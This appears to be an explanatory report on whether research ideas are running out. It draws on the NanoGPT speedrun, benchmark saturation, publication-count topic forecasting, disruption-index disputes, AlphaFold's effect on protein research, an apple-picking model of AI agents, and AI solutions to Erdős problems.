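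The two contributors said that experience hadn't made it quicker to find improvements, because good ideas had become scarcer as their tools and intuitions got better. If they are right, the share of ideas that work fell while their skill at choosing ideas rose, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. One of them spent about three days of a Christmas break trying some 30 ideas. Most failed, and the one that worked was the attention mechanism behind record 58, which cut training time by 3.1%.

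METR asked these contributors about records they had set. It did not count the hours of people who tried and never set one, which it says makes its total too low. If the number of such people grew as the contest got harder, METR's figures would understate the depletion.

A pause in progress is also weak evidence that a direction is finished. The NanoGPT speedrun record stayed close to three minutes for the first half of 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes that ended the pause, each saving between half a second and four seconds. Six of them were engineering improvements, such as loading data while the chips were busy. A reader commented that the contest had seemed saturated after a 15-fold improvement. An S-curve fitted that summer would probably have put the limit near three minutes, but contestants have since halved that time.

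The point where progress flattens also depends on who is searching. The AI agents whose gains nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars were working on this contest, starting from record 78. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5% with budgets of up to $10,000. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would produce a speed-up of about 4%. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them rearrangements of a few settings, and the contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The agents had run out of the kind of idea they were good at finding, while people starting from the same record still had other kinds to try.

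Other teams have since reported further gains from agents. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes agents that made about 10,000 runs on a separate track of the contest, where only the optimizer and some settings can change. The agents cut training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930. On the main track, the company Recursive reports using an automated system to cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, according to the conference site AI Engineer (2026).

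### Scores that cannot pass 100%

Unlike speedruns, most AI benchmarks have a fixed end point. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the research organisation Epoch AI's set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The benchmark can now measure very little further progress.

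A score that can't go above 100% bends into an S-curve even if the ability behind it improves steadily. A common way to model the chance of solving a problem is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

This is the logistic curve again, with ability in place of time and a ceiling set by the scoring. A score of 5% means that ability is 2.9 units below the difficulty of the problems, and 97.6% means that it is 3.7 units above, a gain of about 6.6 units in 14 months. The table's scores between the first and the 14th month are calculated, not observed, and assume that ability rose at a constant rate.

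| Months since July 2025 | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.9 | 5% | |
| 3.5 | −1.3 | 22% | 17 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 59% | 38 |
| 10.5 | 2.0 | 89% | 29 |
| 14 | 3.7 | 97.6% | 9 |
| 17.5 | 5.4 | 99.5% | 2 |

Ability rises by the same amount in every row, but the gain in points falls from 38 to 2. A value model trained on gains in points would wrongly estimate that research had stopped producing progress, because the test had few unsolved problems left. Errors in a benchmark can cause the same mistake at a lower score. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect solver scores about 95%.

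A plateau at a benchmark's maximum score doesn't show whether ideas are running out, because ability could have kept improving or stalled at the same time. Telling these possibilities apart takes harder problems or a measure without an upper limit.

### A measure without a ceiling, and the argument over it

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. METR found that horizons had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a single S-curve to the same data and put its inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Their curve fitted the horizons much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But METR had fitted the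 logarithms of the horizons, which gives the longest ones less weight, and Ge and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't fair.

Later systems soon exceeded that S-curve's ceiling. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point. METR's January 2026 estimate of the horizon for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was about three and a half hours, so a curve with its inflection point that June would have levelled off below about seven hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about 12 hours. The early inflection point looks like an example of the bias that Sandberg and colleagues had described.

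Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for a system's basic abilities and one for reasoning, meaning the training that teaches a system to work through a problem before answering. In their fit, the basic abilities passed their inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning was projected to do so in June 2026. This model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so those tasks can't show whether the levelling-off has happened. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which refits METR's data with different statistical models, questions how useful the horizons are for measuring capability.

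### How successive curves add up

In the two-part model, flattening curves can combine into something close to steady growth. When several factors multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose five factors each grow at the same rate until their inflection points and then level off, with the inflection points spread evenly over time. Their product grows at five times the single rate, then four, three, two and one times, and then stops growing. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of factors. Over a few years of noisy data, this gradually slowing growth is easy to mistake for exponential growth.

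Growth stays steady only if new approaches keep arriving. If a new approach appears every two years and each one eventually improves performance tenfold, the total rises tenfold every two years on average, even though every individual curve flattens. If a new approach appears only every four years, the growth rate halves. Exponential growth can therefore last a long time even when every direction that contributed to it is severely depleted, and whether it continues depends on the supply of new instruments and methods.

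The speedrun may be a small example. Changes to the network's design dominated its early records. Attention mechanisms and ways of splitting work between chips became more common in the middle, and improvements to the optimizer and low-level code picked up later. The steady $2,500 for each further 1% could be the combined result of several directions, each with falling payoffs, as contestants moved from one to the next. A value model trained on the first 20 records would have learned to favour changes to the network's design just before much of the progress began to come from other kinds of change.

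## Publication records and the life cycle of research topics

Most research directions lack a public record as complete as the NanoGPT speedrun's, but nearly all produce papers. People who study science count those papers to see which topics are growing or fading, and a laboratory with no better data on past outcomes could train a value model on the same counts.

### How researchers find and date topics

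One way to find topics is to group papers that cite each other. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, has 4,521 such citation clusters and uses a language model to match them to standard fields, as Berkes and Gaetani (2026) explain in *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas*. Burst detection uses words instead, assuming that a word's use switches between a normal rate and a much higher one, and dates the start of a burst to when the rate rises. Topic models identify groups of words that tend to appear in the same papers, without a preset list of topics. Researchers can check a topic's coherence, meaning how often its leading words occur together.

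Researchers date a topic's birth to the first year with three, five or ten papers, depending on the threshold they choose. Errors in the records can also move the date by years. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) lists several such errors in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. PubMed's software treats "SOF" as sofosbuvir, a hepatitis C drug first described in 2010, but reproductive biologists have used the abbreviation since the 1970s for a fluid in which they grow embryos. When Gracia dated the drug's rise, 26 of the 34 records attached to it were about something else.

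PubMed's official index terms cause a different problem because they can be added to a paper years after publication. One term created in 2019 appears on articles from 2006. A value model trained on such records would use information that was not available in 2006, because the term shows that the paper's topic later became important enough to have one.

### Detecting topics before they take off

Most of the field uses Rotolo, Hicks and Martin's definition of an emerging topic, which includes novelty, fast growth and coherence. Of these attributes, researchers measure growth most often, according to *Emerging and established topics in drone research* (2026). But a list of growing topics is impressive only if most topics don't grow. Such lists are also hard to evaluate. Gracia searched public sources in September 2026 and found no company or public programme that publishes an assessment of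 its own past lists.

Gracia calls a topic a champion if its yearly number of papers at least triples within three years and reaches 100, and a failure if the number falls by 30% or more. Of the topics Gracia tracked in PubMed, 1.4% became champions and 9.4% failed. The table shows how simple methods did when each picked 20 topics a year from 2017 to 2022, for a total of 120 per method.

| Method | Champions | Failures |
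|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Most papers in the previous year | 0 | 5 |
| Fastest recent growth | 22 | 47 |
| Burst detection | 45 | 10 |

Picking the fastest-growing topics found 12 times as many champions as picking at random, but also more than four times as many failures. Topics that have just grown rapidly often decline soon afterward.

Gracia's own detector picked 85 champions and only 3 failures. However, it first narrows the field to a pool in which random choice would find about 27 champions, so its ranking is about three times better than chance. Gracia's company keeps the method secret, and Gracia developed it knowing how these topics had turned out. One revision looked good only because its test used data up to 2025, including the later drop in COVID-19 papers, to judge topics picked in 2021. The real test will come in 2029 and 2030, when six lists of predictions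 that Gracia has sealed with dated digital fingerprints are judged.

The base rates also changed during the test. The share of topics that failed rose from 3.6% for those tracked in 2017 to 15.8% for those tracked in 2022, while the share of champions halved. A detector that stayed equally good at picking topics would have had a lower hit rate by the end.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied 80,814 papers from five AI conferences. They flagged a topic as about to take off if it was new, had recently grown at least 2.5-fold in a year, had appeared at three or more of the conferences and was still fairly small. They set the thresholds using data up to 2021, applied them to 223 topics in 2022, and counted a topic as a success if its number of papers at least tripled by 2025. Of the 71 topics they flagged, 19 succeeded, as did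 11 that they had not flagged.

Of the topics, 13.5% were good (the base rate). The method picked 63% of the good topics and 27% of the bad ones, so 27% of its picks were good (its hit rate). If the base rate halved and the method still picked the same shares of good and bad topics, its hit rate would fall to about 14%.

Even the 27% may be too high, because Khanbayov and Kurban designed their criteria around five famous cases, including large language models and diffusion models (which generate images from noise), and both surged during the test period. The definition of success also depends on how fast the whole field grows. Accepted papers rose from 8,733 in 2022 to 19,800 in 2025, so a topic that kept its share would have grown 2.3-fold. Federated learning (training a model on data that stays on many separate devices) counted as a false alarm although it grew 2.5-fold.

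Earlier forecasts did well in some fields and years. Gracia's review describes a 2020 study by Klavans and Boyack that covered about 100,000 groups of papers. The study used the critical success index, which is the number of correct forecasts divided by the sum of all forecasts and misses, and beat its 25% target in six of nine areas of science. By the same measure, Khanbayov and Kurban's method scores 19/(71 + 11), or 23%. AUGUR, a system that looks for older computer-science topics whose researchers are starting to work together, reached a precision (the share of its forecasts that were correct) of up to 86% in its early test years but did worse in later ones. Its developers attribute the decline to topics that had not yet appeared in their reference list.

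### Waves of new words in computer science

These methods follow one topic at a time, whereas Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, measured how the whole stock of ideas in computer science rises and falls around a breakthrough. They took 7.2 million English-language papers published between 1990 and 2025 and treated each distinct noun in the titles and abstracts as an idea. A noun is "stable" in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. An idea is born when its noun first becomes stable, and dies when its noun has not been stable for three years in a row. Active ideas are those that have been born and have not died.

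They split the record at AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, and at the transformer in 2017. In each period, they fitted the number of active ideas, V, with a logistic S-curve, L, that starts from the level inherited from the period before. From a saturation year T onwards, they multiplied the curve by a decaying term:

V(t) = L(t) · e^(−q(t − T))

If q were 0.05, the number of active ideas would be about 5% below the S-curve one year after T and 22% below it after five years.

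After each breakthrough, the share of new ideas jumped and then declined, and the ceiling of the fitted curve rose. The number of active ideas later fell below that ceiling, modestly after AlexNet and steeply after the transformer. Since large language models took off in 2022, the number has begun to bend downwards before reaching its new ceiling. Lu and colleagues conclude that ideas run out faster after stronger breakthroughs.

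They argue that a strong breakthrough draws so many people to one approach that the field stops developing the other ideas that would have led to the next breakthrough. This differs from ordinary depletion. In Weitzman's model, which treats research as the crossing of existing ideas, it would mean fewer ideas left to cross.

There is good evidence that attention has narrowed. Between 2017 and 2025, AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% to over 55%. The Gini coefficient of the most prominent keywords, which is 0 when all are used equally and close to 1 when a few dominate, rose from 0.26 to 0.33 after decades of little change. Of about 919,000 moves between AI, computer systems and theory, 54% ended in AI. Lu and colleagues say that mid-career researchers were the most likely to move, but they count age from a person's first publication, so the peak, at 31.8 years, would be closer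 to retirement than to mid-career.

Peer review also shows signs of strain. Between 2017 and 2025, reviewers' average confidence in their own judgement fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale, across 73,089 reviews. Lu and colleagues also simulated a rule, now common at AI conferences, that requires people who submit more papers to review more. In the simulation, the rule narrowed the range of accepted topics because prolific authors favoured work like their own. Lu and colleagues present this result as an illustration, not a forecast.

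A similar pattern appeared in structural biology, which studies the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. New ideas rose and fell around improvements in cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, and then, less strongly, around AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. New ideas were declining before a leading journal named cryo-electron microscopy its method of the year in 2015.

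### How much the waves prove

Nouns are a rough proxy for ideas. Counting births misses new uses of old words, such as "attention" in a neural network, and can include the brand names of minor products. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with phrases instead of single words, which helps capture terms such as "diffusion model". But a word can be born only once, so births have to fall after a burst of new vocabulary, even if the work goes well, and advances such as making a network train twice as fast rarely require a new noun.

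The threshold of ten papers doesn't explain the decline, since a growing number of papers makes it easier for a noun to qualify.

The fitted curve is a bigger problem. Its last term can only pull the count down, so every fitted wave must end in a decline, and the data determine only when and how fast. The formula has six adjustable numbers, and the AlexNet period from 2012 to 2017 has only six yearly counts, so it can fit them closely whatever caused them. Lu and colleagues tested other ways of extracting ideas but not other shapes of curve. The claim that each exhaustion is steeper than the last also rests on very few breakthroughs.

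They acknowledge that the period since 2022 is too short for a definite claim about large language models. Their data may also exaggerate the recent downturn. A noun counts as stable in 2024 only if ten papers use it in 2025, but their copy of OpenAlex dates from December 2025, when many of that year's papers were probably still missing.

### Whether papers have become less disruptive

The best-known claim of decline based on publication records relies on citations rather than words. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less disruptive, meaning less likely to make later researchers stop citing earlier work. They studied 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010, according to Axios' *What's slowing down disruptive science* (2023).

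They used the CD index, which looks at the papers published in the five years after the one being scored:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A paper's disruption index is (F − B)/(F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. If F is 60, B is 20 and R is 20, the index is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. The index ranges from −1 to 1.

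If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are zero, and a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Suppose every paper's true score is 0, but missing references give 20% of old records and 5% of recent ones a score of 1. The average score would fall from 0.20 to 0.05 even if science had not changed.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that flaws in the data drove the measured decline in disruptiveness. A bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a disruptiveness score of 1 from the original charts, though the averages included them. When they removed these records, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They also checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and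 no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the decline remains when they leave out every paper without references, even in the critics' database. Between 1945 and 2010, the average paper's disruptiveness score fell by about 15.5 percentile points, compared with a 28-point rise in team size. They also blamed the critics' data, which include editorials and other items that rarely cite anything. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues checked, 48 were also in the original study's database, which recorded references for 45 of them. Some works also have no references because they really are new, as with several founding patents in biotechnology.

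*Nature* published the critique and a reply together in August 2026. VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, says that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but that this doesn't show that science is becoming more disruptive. The critique's title states only that errors "can partially drive" the decline. INSEAD, Park's business school, says that the decline persists in the critics' own tests and is large.

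Both sides can be partly right because they measure the size of the decline differently. Park and colleagues estimate that adding 0.082 to a median paper's score would lift it to the 93rd percentile, so most scores must lie close together. A change that looks small on a chart of average scores can therefore be large in percentile points.

Other critics think the index itself is biased. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, attribute the bias to the growth in citations over time. Longer reference lists make it more likely that a later paper will cite at least one of a paper's references, which raises B and R. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023) found many missing citations in patent data and, after correcting for them, saw disruption rise in several areas related to computing.

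Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), who include the three researchers behind the original study, list 105 studies of the question and find the evidence largely consistent in direction. Some of these studies use no citations, so missing references can't explain every result. But the number of studies matters less if many share the same databases. A fall in disruption also isn't the same as a fall in payoff, since a paper that builds on earlier work instead of replacing it can still be very valuable. The index doesn't help much with forecasting either. Gracia found that averaging it over a topic's papers did no better than chance at finding future champions in the detector's pool of candidates.

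### New ideas that stay closer to home

Research payoffs could also fall because fewer fields use each discovery. Berkes and Gaetani identified medical and biological terms that first appeared in PubMed abstracts between 1980 and 2009. For each term, they compared the papers that introduced it with those that used it within ten years. They used a language model to convert each abstract into a list of numbers, with similar abstracts close together. They then measured how far the idea had spread by the median distance between the two groups.

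Ideas introduced in 2009 spread less far than those from 1980, by about 0.06 on this scale, or half a standard deviation. To check whether this was because papers in general had become more alike, Berkes and Gaetani replaced the papers that used each idea with random papers from the same year and subject. With random papers, the distance rose slightly instead of falling.

They attribute the narrowing to the burden of knowledge. New ideas increasingly come from specialists, who describe them in more technical language that outsiders struggle to follow. The share of common words in the abstracts that introduced new ideas fell from 83.4% in the first half of the period to 79.3% in the second, and ideas described in plainer words spread further. But the data cover only health and life sciences, so the study misses biological ideas taken up mainly by engineers or computer scientists.

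In this account, discoveries can be as frequent and as good as ever but bring less benefit because fewer people outside the field use them. A value model could then correctly predict which experiments will work but overestimate the value of their results.

### Attention and payoff

All of these measures depend on what researchers write and cite, not on what their work achieves. Gracia tested whether a stronger early rise in papers predicted which of 125 drug molecules would survive, 109 of which did. Ranking the molecules by that rise placed a survivor above a failure 49.6% of the time, about what chance would give, though the estimate is imprecise with only 16 failures.

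A topic can also fade because the problem is solved or has become part of something larger. Gracia's rule counts COVID-19 as a failure because papers about it declined after the pandemic. At ACL, a leading conference on language processing, papers on neural machine translation peaked in 2019, and Khanbayov and Kurban show large language models becoming the main topic. The original transformer paper's share of citations has fallen too, although language models are still built on transformers. A value model trained on these counts would rate the transformer as a declining direction.

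A value model trained to predict growth in papers can also make the opposite mistake, recommending a topic in which each paper achieves less. Bloom and colleagues counted cancer papers as research effort, not as results. If they were right to, this is happening in any topic where the number of papers grows but patients do no better than before.

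## What new instruments and methods add to the stock of easy problems

Counts of words and citations can show new ideas rising and falling around a tool such as cryo-electron microscopy or AlphaFold, but they can't show that the tool made problems easier. The claim that tools do this is much older than the counts. In the 1980s, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued that new instruments often open up a subject before anyone has a theory about it. Galileo, for example, found Jupiter's moons with a telescope and could not have found them by reasoning alone. Price called this "artificial revelation". The economic historian Joel Mokyr uses the same idea against forecasts that growth must fade as the easy discoveries run out. He accepts that people make the easiest discoveries first, but argues that they also develop tools that make harder ones easier.

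Historical examples don't show what would have happened without the tool. The sudden release of a tool that helps with some problems but not others gives a better test, and protein science has had such a release.

### Proteins before and after AlphaFold

Cheap DNA sequencing gave biologists the amino-acid sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins. How a protein works depends on the shape its sequence folds into, and finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Experimenters have found the shapes of about 130,000 proteins since the 1970s, less than 0.1% of those known. Sequencing therefore created a huge stock of problems that were still hard to solve.

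AlphaFold2, built by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, partly by comparing related sequences from many organisms. It therefore relies on data that earlier sequencing tools produced. In a prediction contest where a score of 90 counts as equal to an experiment, winning teams rarely scored above 40 up to 2016. DeepMind's first version scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 in 2020.

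In July 2021 DeepMind put 365,000 predicted protein structures online, and a year later the collection covered more than 200 million proteins. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) used the release as a natural experiment, because a prediction added little for a protein whose structure experimenters had already solved but was mostly new information for an unsolved one. They counted the papers published on each of 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024, leaving out papers about the structures themselves. Only about 8% of the proteins in their source database had an experimental structure before the release.

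They compared growth rates because solved proteins had attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers each as unsolved ones. If papers on solved proteins rise from 1,000 to 1,100 a year while papers on unsolved ones rise from 500 to 660, the first group grows by 10% and the second by 32%. Research on unsolved proteins then rises 20% relative to research on solved ones, since 1.32/1.10 = 1.2. This method assumes the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AlphaFold2, as they roughly had before 2021.

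Hill and Stein found that research on unsolved proteins rose by 16–25% relative to research on solved ones, depending on how they counted papers that cover several proteins. By 2024 the gap had reached 35–40%. When they also counted a protein as solved if experimenters had solved a fairly distant relative, the average effect shrank to 7–17%.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that AlphaFold, rather than some other change around 2021, caused the shift. Papers on unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50% more often than papers on solved ones did. DeepMind also made no predictions for proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids, so Hill and Stein compared short unsolved proteins on either side of that limit. Research on the predicted ones rose about 14-fold relative to research on the others. The estimate for 2024 alone could be anywhere from 2-fold to 200-fold, so this comparison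 supports the direction of the effect but gives little information about its size.

AlphaFold2, for example, made it easier to work out how zebrafish sperm and eggs recognise each other. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that a protein on the egg was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold2 supplied the structure of another protein, Tmem81, which nobody had known was involved in reproduction. The team guessed that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join up to recognise the egg, then confirmed this by experiment.

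### What the AlphaFold studies measure

These figures count papers, so they measure effort, not payoff. The rise is also relative to solved proteins, so some of it could come from people leaving those for unsolved ones. The figures on papers per protein imply that unsolved proteins received roughly half of all the papers before the release. Even if none of the extra papers came from such switching, a rise of about 20% in that half would have increased the total by only about a tenth.

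After AlphaFold's release, experimenters kept solving protein structures at about the same rate, but their methods changed. Crystallographers usually start from the known structure of a similar protein, which is faster than building a model from nothing. Before 2021 they used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a close solved relative than for proteins with one. By early 2024 the gap was under ten points, and more than half of the structures solved this way for proteins without a close relative had an AlphaFold prediction as their reported starting model. So AlphaFold may have let researchers solve harder structures instead of more of them, which would not show up in a count of structures.

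Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, come closest to observing depletion and replenishment in the same data. They tracked 245,396 experimental structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after the release of AlphaFold2. Before then, nearly all proteins remained unsolved, but the ones that were easy to attempt had become scarcer. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* similarly reports that individual researchers who build on AlphaFold2 are more likely to submit structures unlike those already known. That comparison is weaker evidence of an effect, because people who adopt the tool may already have been more adventurous or productive. Hill and Stein avoid the problem by comparing proteins instead of people.

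The new easy problems did not extend to early drug research. Hill and Stein counted laboratory tests of whether candidate drugs act on a protein, and found no rise for previously unsolved proteins up to 2024, though the data are noisy and omit many tests that companies never publish. They think the more likely explanation is that a structure alone isn't enough, since somebody must first establish what the protein does in a disease. Biologists may also have already solved the proteins that matter most for medicine, but one estimate is that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of those. Hill and Stein find more basic research on how the previously unsolved proteins relate to disease, so drug work may follow.

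AI tools don't always broaden research. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, Hao and colleagues found that natural scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics studied narrowed by 4.63%. One possible reason is that many AI tools work best where data are plentiful, which draws people to well-studied subjects. AlphaFold2, by contrast, was almost equally confident about solved and unsolved proteins, and DeepMind published predictions for both. Hill and Stein describe its effect as broadening research, and note that the same happened in other settings when scientists gained wider access to data.

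### A new agent as a taller apple picker

AlphaFold2 was one large release, whereas AI agents that do research arrive in a series, each more capable than the last. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe what such a series might do to a research direction. They picture possible improvements as apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, slowly. An agent is cheaper and faster but can reach only the lower part. If q is the share of apples within the agent's reach, then

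apples left = q · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − q) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples. The first term covers the low apples, which people and agents are both picking, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose agents can reach half the tree, people find 63% of whatever remains for each $1 million spent on them (r_H = 1, with spending in millions), and agents search ten times as fast per dollar.

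| Amount spent | Apples left if all of it goes to agents | Apples left if all of it goes to people |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 68% | 90% |
| $200,000 | 57% | 82% |
| $500,000 | 50% | 61% |
| $1 million | 50% | 37% |
| $2 million | 50% | 14% |

The agents are far ahead at first, but by $500,000 they have picked nearly everything they can reach, and people overtake them at around $700,000. The best plan with these numbers is to spend the first $220,000 on agents and everything after that on people, because at $220,000 an extra dollar buys the same number of apples either way.

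Now suppose people keep picking until they have halved what was left, so that 28% of the original apples remain. A stronger agent then arrives that can reach 60% of the tree, but this includes only about 8 of the remaining 28 percentage points. It picks most of those apples quickly, and then its returns collapse too. Each generation of agents brings a jump, after which progress returns to the pace that people set. This differs from the models of AI research in which better systems speed up progress permanently.

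How good an agent seems also depends on who has already worked on the problem. An agent looks very good on code that people have tuned but no agent has worked on, and much worse on its second run. Cunningham and Shetty guess that agents in March 2026 could improve well-studied code by about as much as a professional could in a week, though elsewhere in the same note they say a month. Running the agent twice would not give two weeks' worth of improvement. A value model trained on an agent's first results would therefore overestimate the return on further spending on the same agent.

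There is some evidence that real agents behave like this. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on code he had already tuned. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, mostly small adjustments to settings, which together made training about 11% faster. The agents that METR set to work on the NanoGPT speedrun also stalled. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, suggests that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all, so their returns fall off more steeply than people's.

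The model leaves out much of what Price and Mokyr had in mind. In it, a stronger agent makes some hard problems easy, but no new problems are added. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that their model omits the way discoveries by people make room for further discoveries by agents. They also expect real jumps to blur together, because companies update agents so often.

If the tree is AI research itself, each apple makes the next agent taller. Progress then continues without people if the number of apples gained per unit of height, multiplied by the height gained per apple, exceeds 1. If the product is 0.8, one extra point of height leads to another 0.8, then 0.64, and the gains shrink toward a total of about five points, including the first. If it is 1.2, each gain is larger than the one before. The result depends on how densely apples are packed just above the agents' current reach, which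 nobody has measured.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to look for jumps of this kind, because lists of unsolved problems existed before AI could solve any of them. The best known list comes from Paul Erdős, who posed well over a thousand problems before his death in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester (not the economist behind the study of research productivity), collects them on a website, which listed 652 as still open in August 2026.

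AI's first successes on Erdős problems were mostly on neglected ones. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Thomas Bloom had hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave the hard ones. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 2026).

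In the same month, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The problem was hard. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* notes that the best upper bound had not moved since 1984, and that the solution used tools from a distant field. The tools were not new. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new but had worked like an amazing mathematician.

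To find out how far AI could get with the harder problems, Epoch AI asked Thomas Bloom to choose the most interesting and difficult ones still open. He chose 68 in August 2026, before anyone had solved them. The timing matters because Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as whatever an agent can reach, so by their definition every solved problem was easy.

Epoch gave five AI models one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with $300 and 72 hours of working time, and required a proof that a computer could check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more. The table combines all of Astra's attempts, and the last row covers the unsolved problems that it tried at least twice.

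| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Problems 74 and 126 look easy, since Astra solved them cheaply every time, and most of the rest look out of reach. The three in the middle show that the boundary isn't sharp and that spending more finds more solutions, but at a rising price. The fixed-budget run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 for each of its two solutions. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), so the next three solutions cost more than $60,000 each.

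The number of solved problems had jumped again by 29 October 2026, to 17 of the 68, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) attributes many of the solutions to a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs that month. Without the number of failed attempts, though, it is hard to say how much easier the problems had become. After OpenAI announced ten other mathematical results in August, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many.

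### Whether the solved problems were the easy ones

Mathematicians' judgements of the five problems that Astra solved are still provisional, and Adamczewski and Bloom say mathematicians have not yet properly digested the proofs. Problem 1, from 1931, was probably the oldest open Erdős problem, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious one. Astra disproved it using linear algebra. The argument for problem 74 is elementary and shows that Erdős and his co-authors had guessed wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom thought in advance that solutions to the chosen problems would probably contain important new ideas, but they warn that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. The formal proofs guarantee that the answers are correct, but not that the methods will be useful elsewhere.

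A problem can also stay unsolved because nobody has asked an existing system the right question. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes a report that two models released before Astra had since proved one of the ten August results in an ordinary chat window. Two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, told *Quanta Magazine* that GPT-5.2 made little headway when told a problem was unsolved, so they presented problems as easier than they were. Some of what looks like a jump in ability may therefore come from more people trying more problems in better ways. The older model could have produced those gains, contrary to the assumption that laboratories use each agent until its returns run out.

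Solving a hard problem can make others easier, which the fixed tree rules out. Within days of the unit distance result, mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems. Four of them, including Thomas Bloom, later disproved a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of sets of numbers. This is closer to what Mokyr means by a ladder than solving a list of neglected problems is. But nobody has counted how many problems a typical AI solution makes easier, and a prominent result is likely to help with more of them than an obscure one.

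### Whether new tools keep pace with depletion

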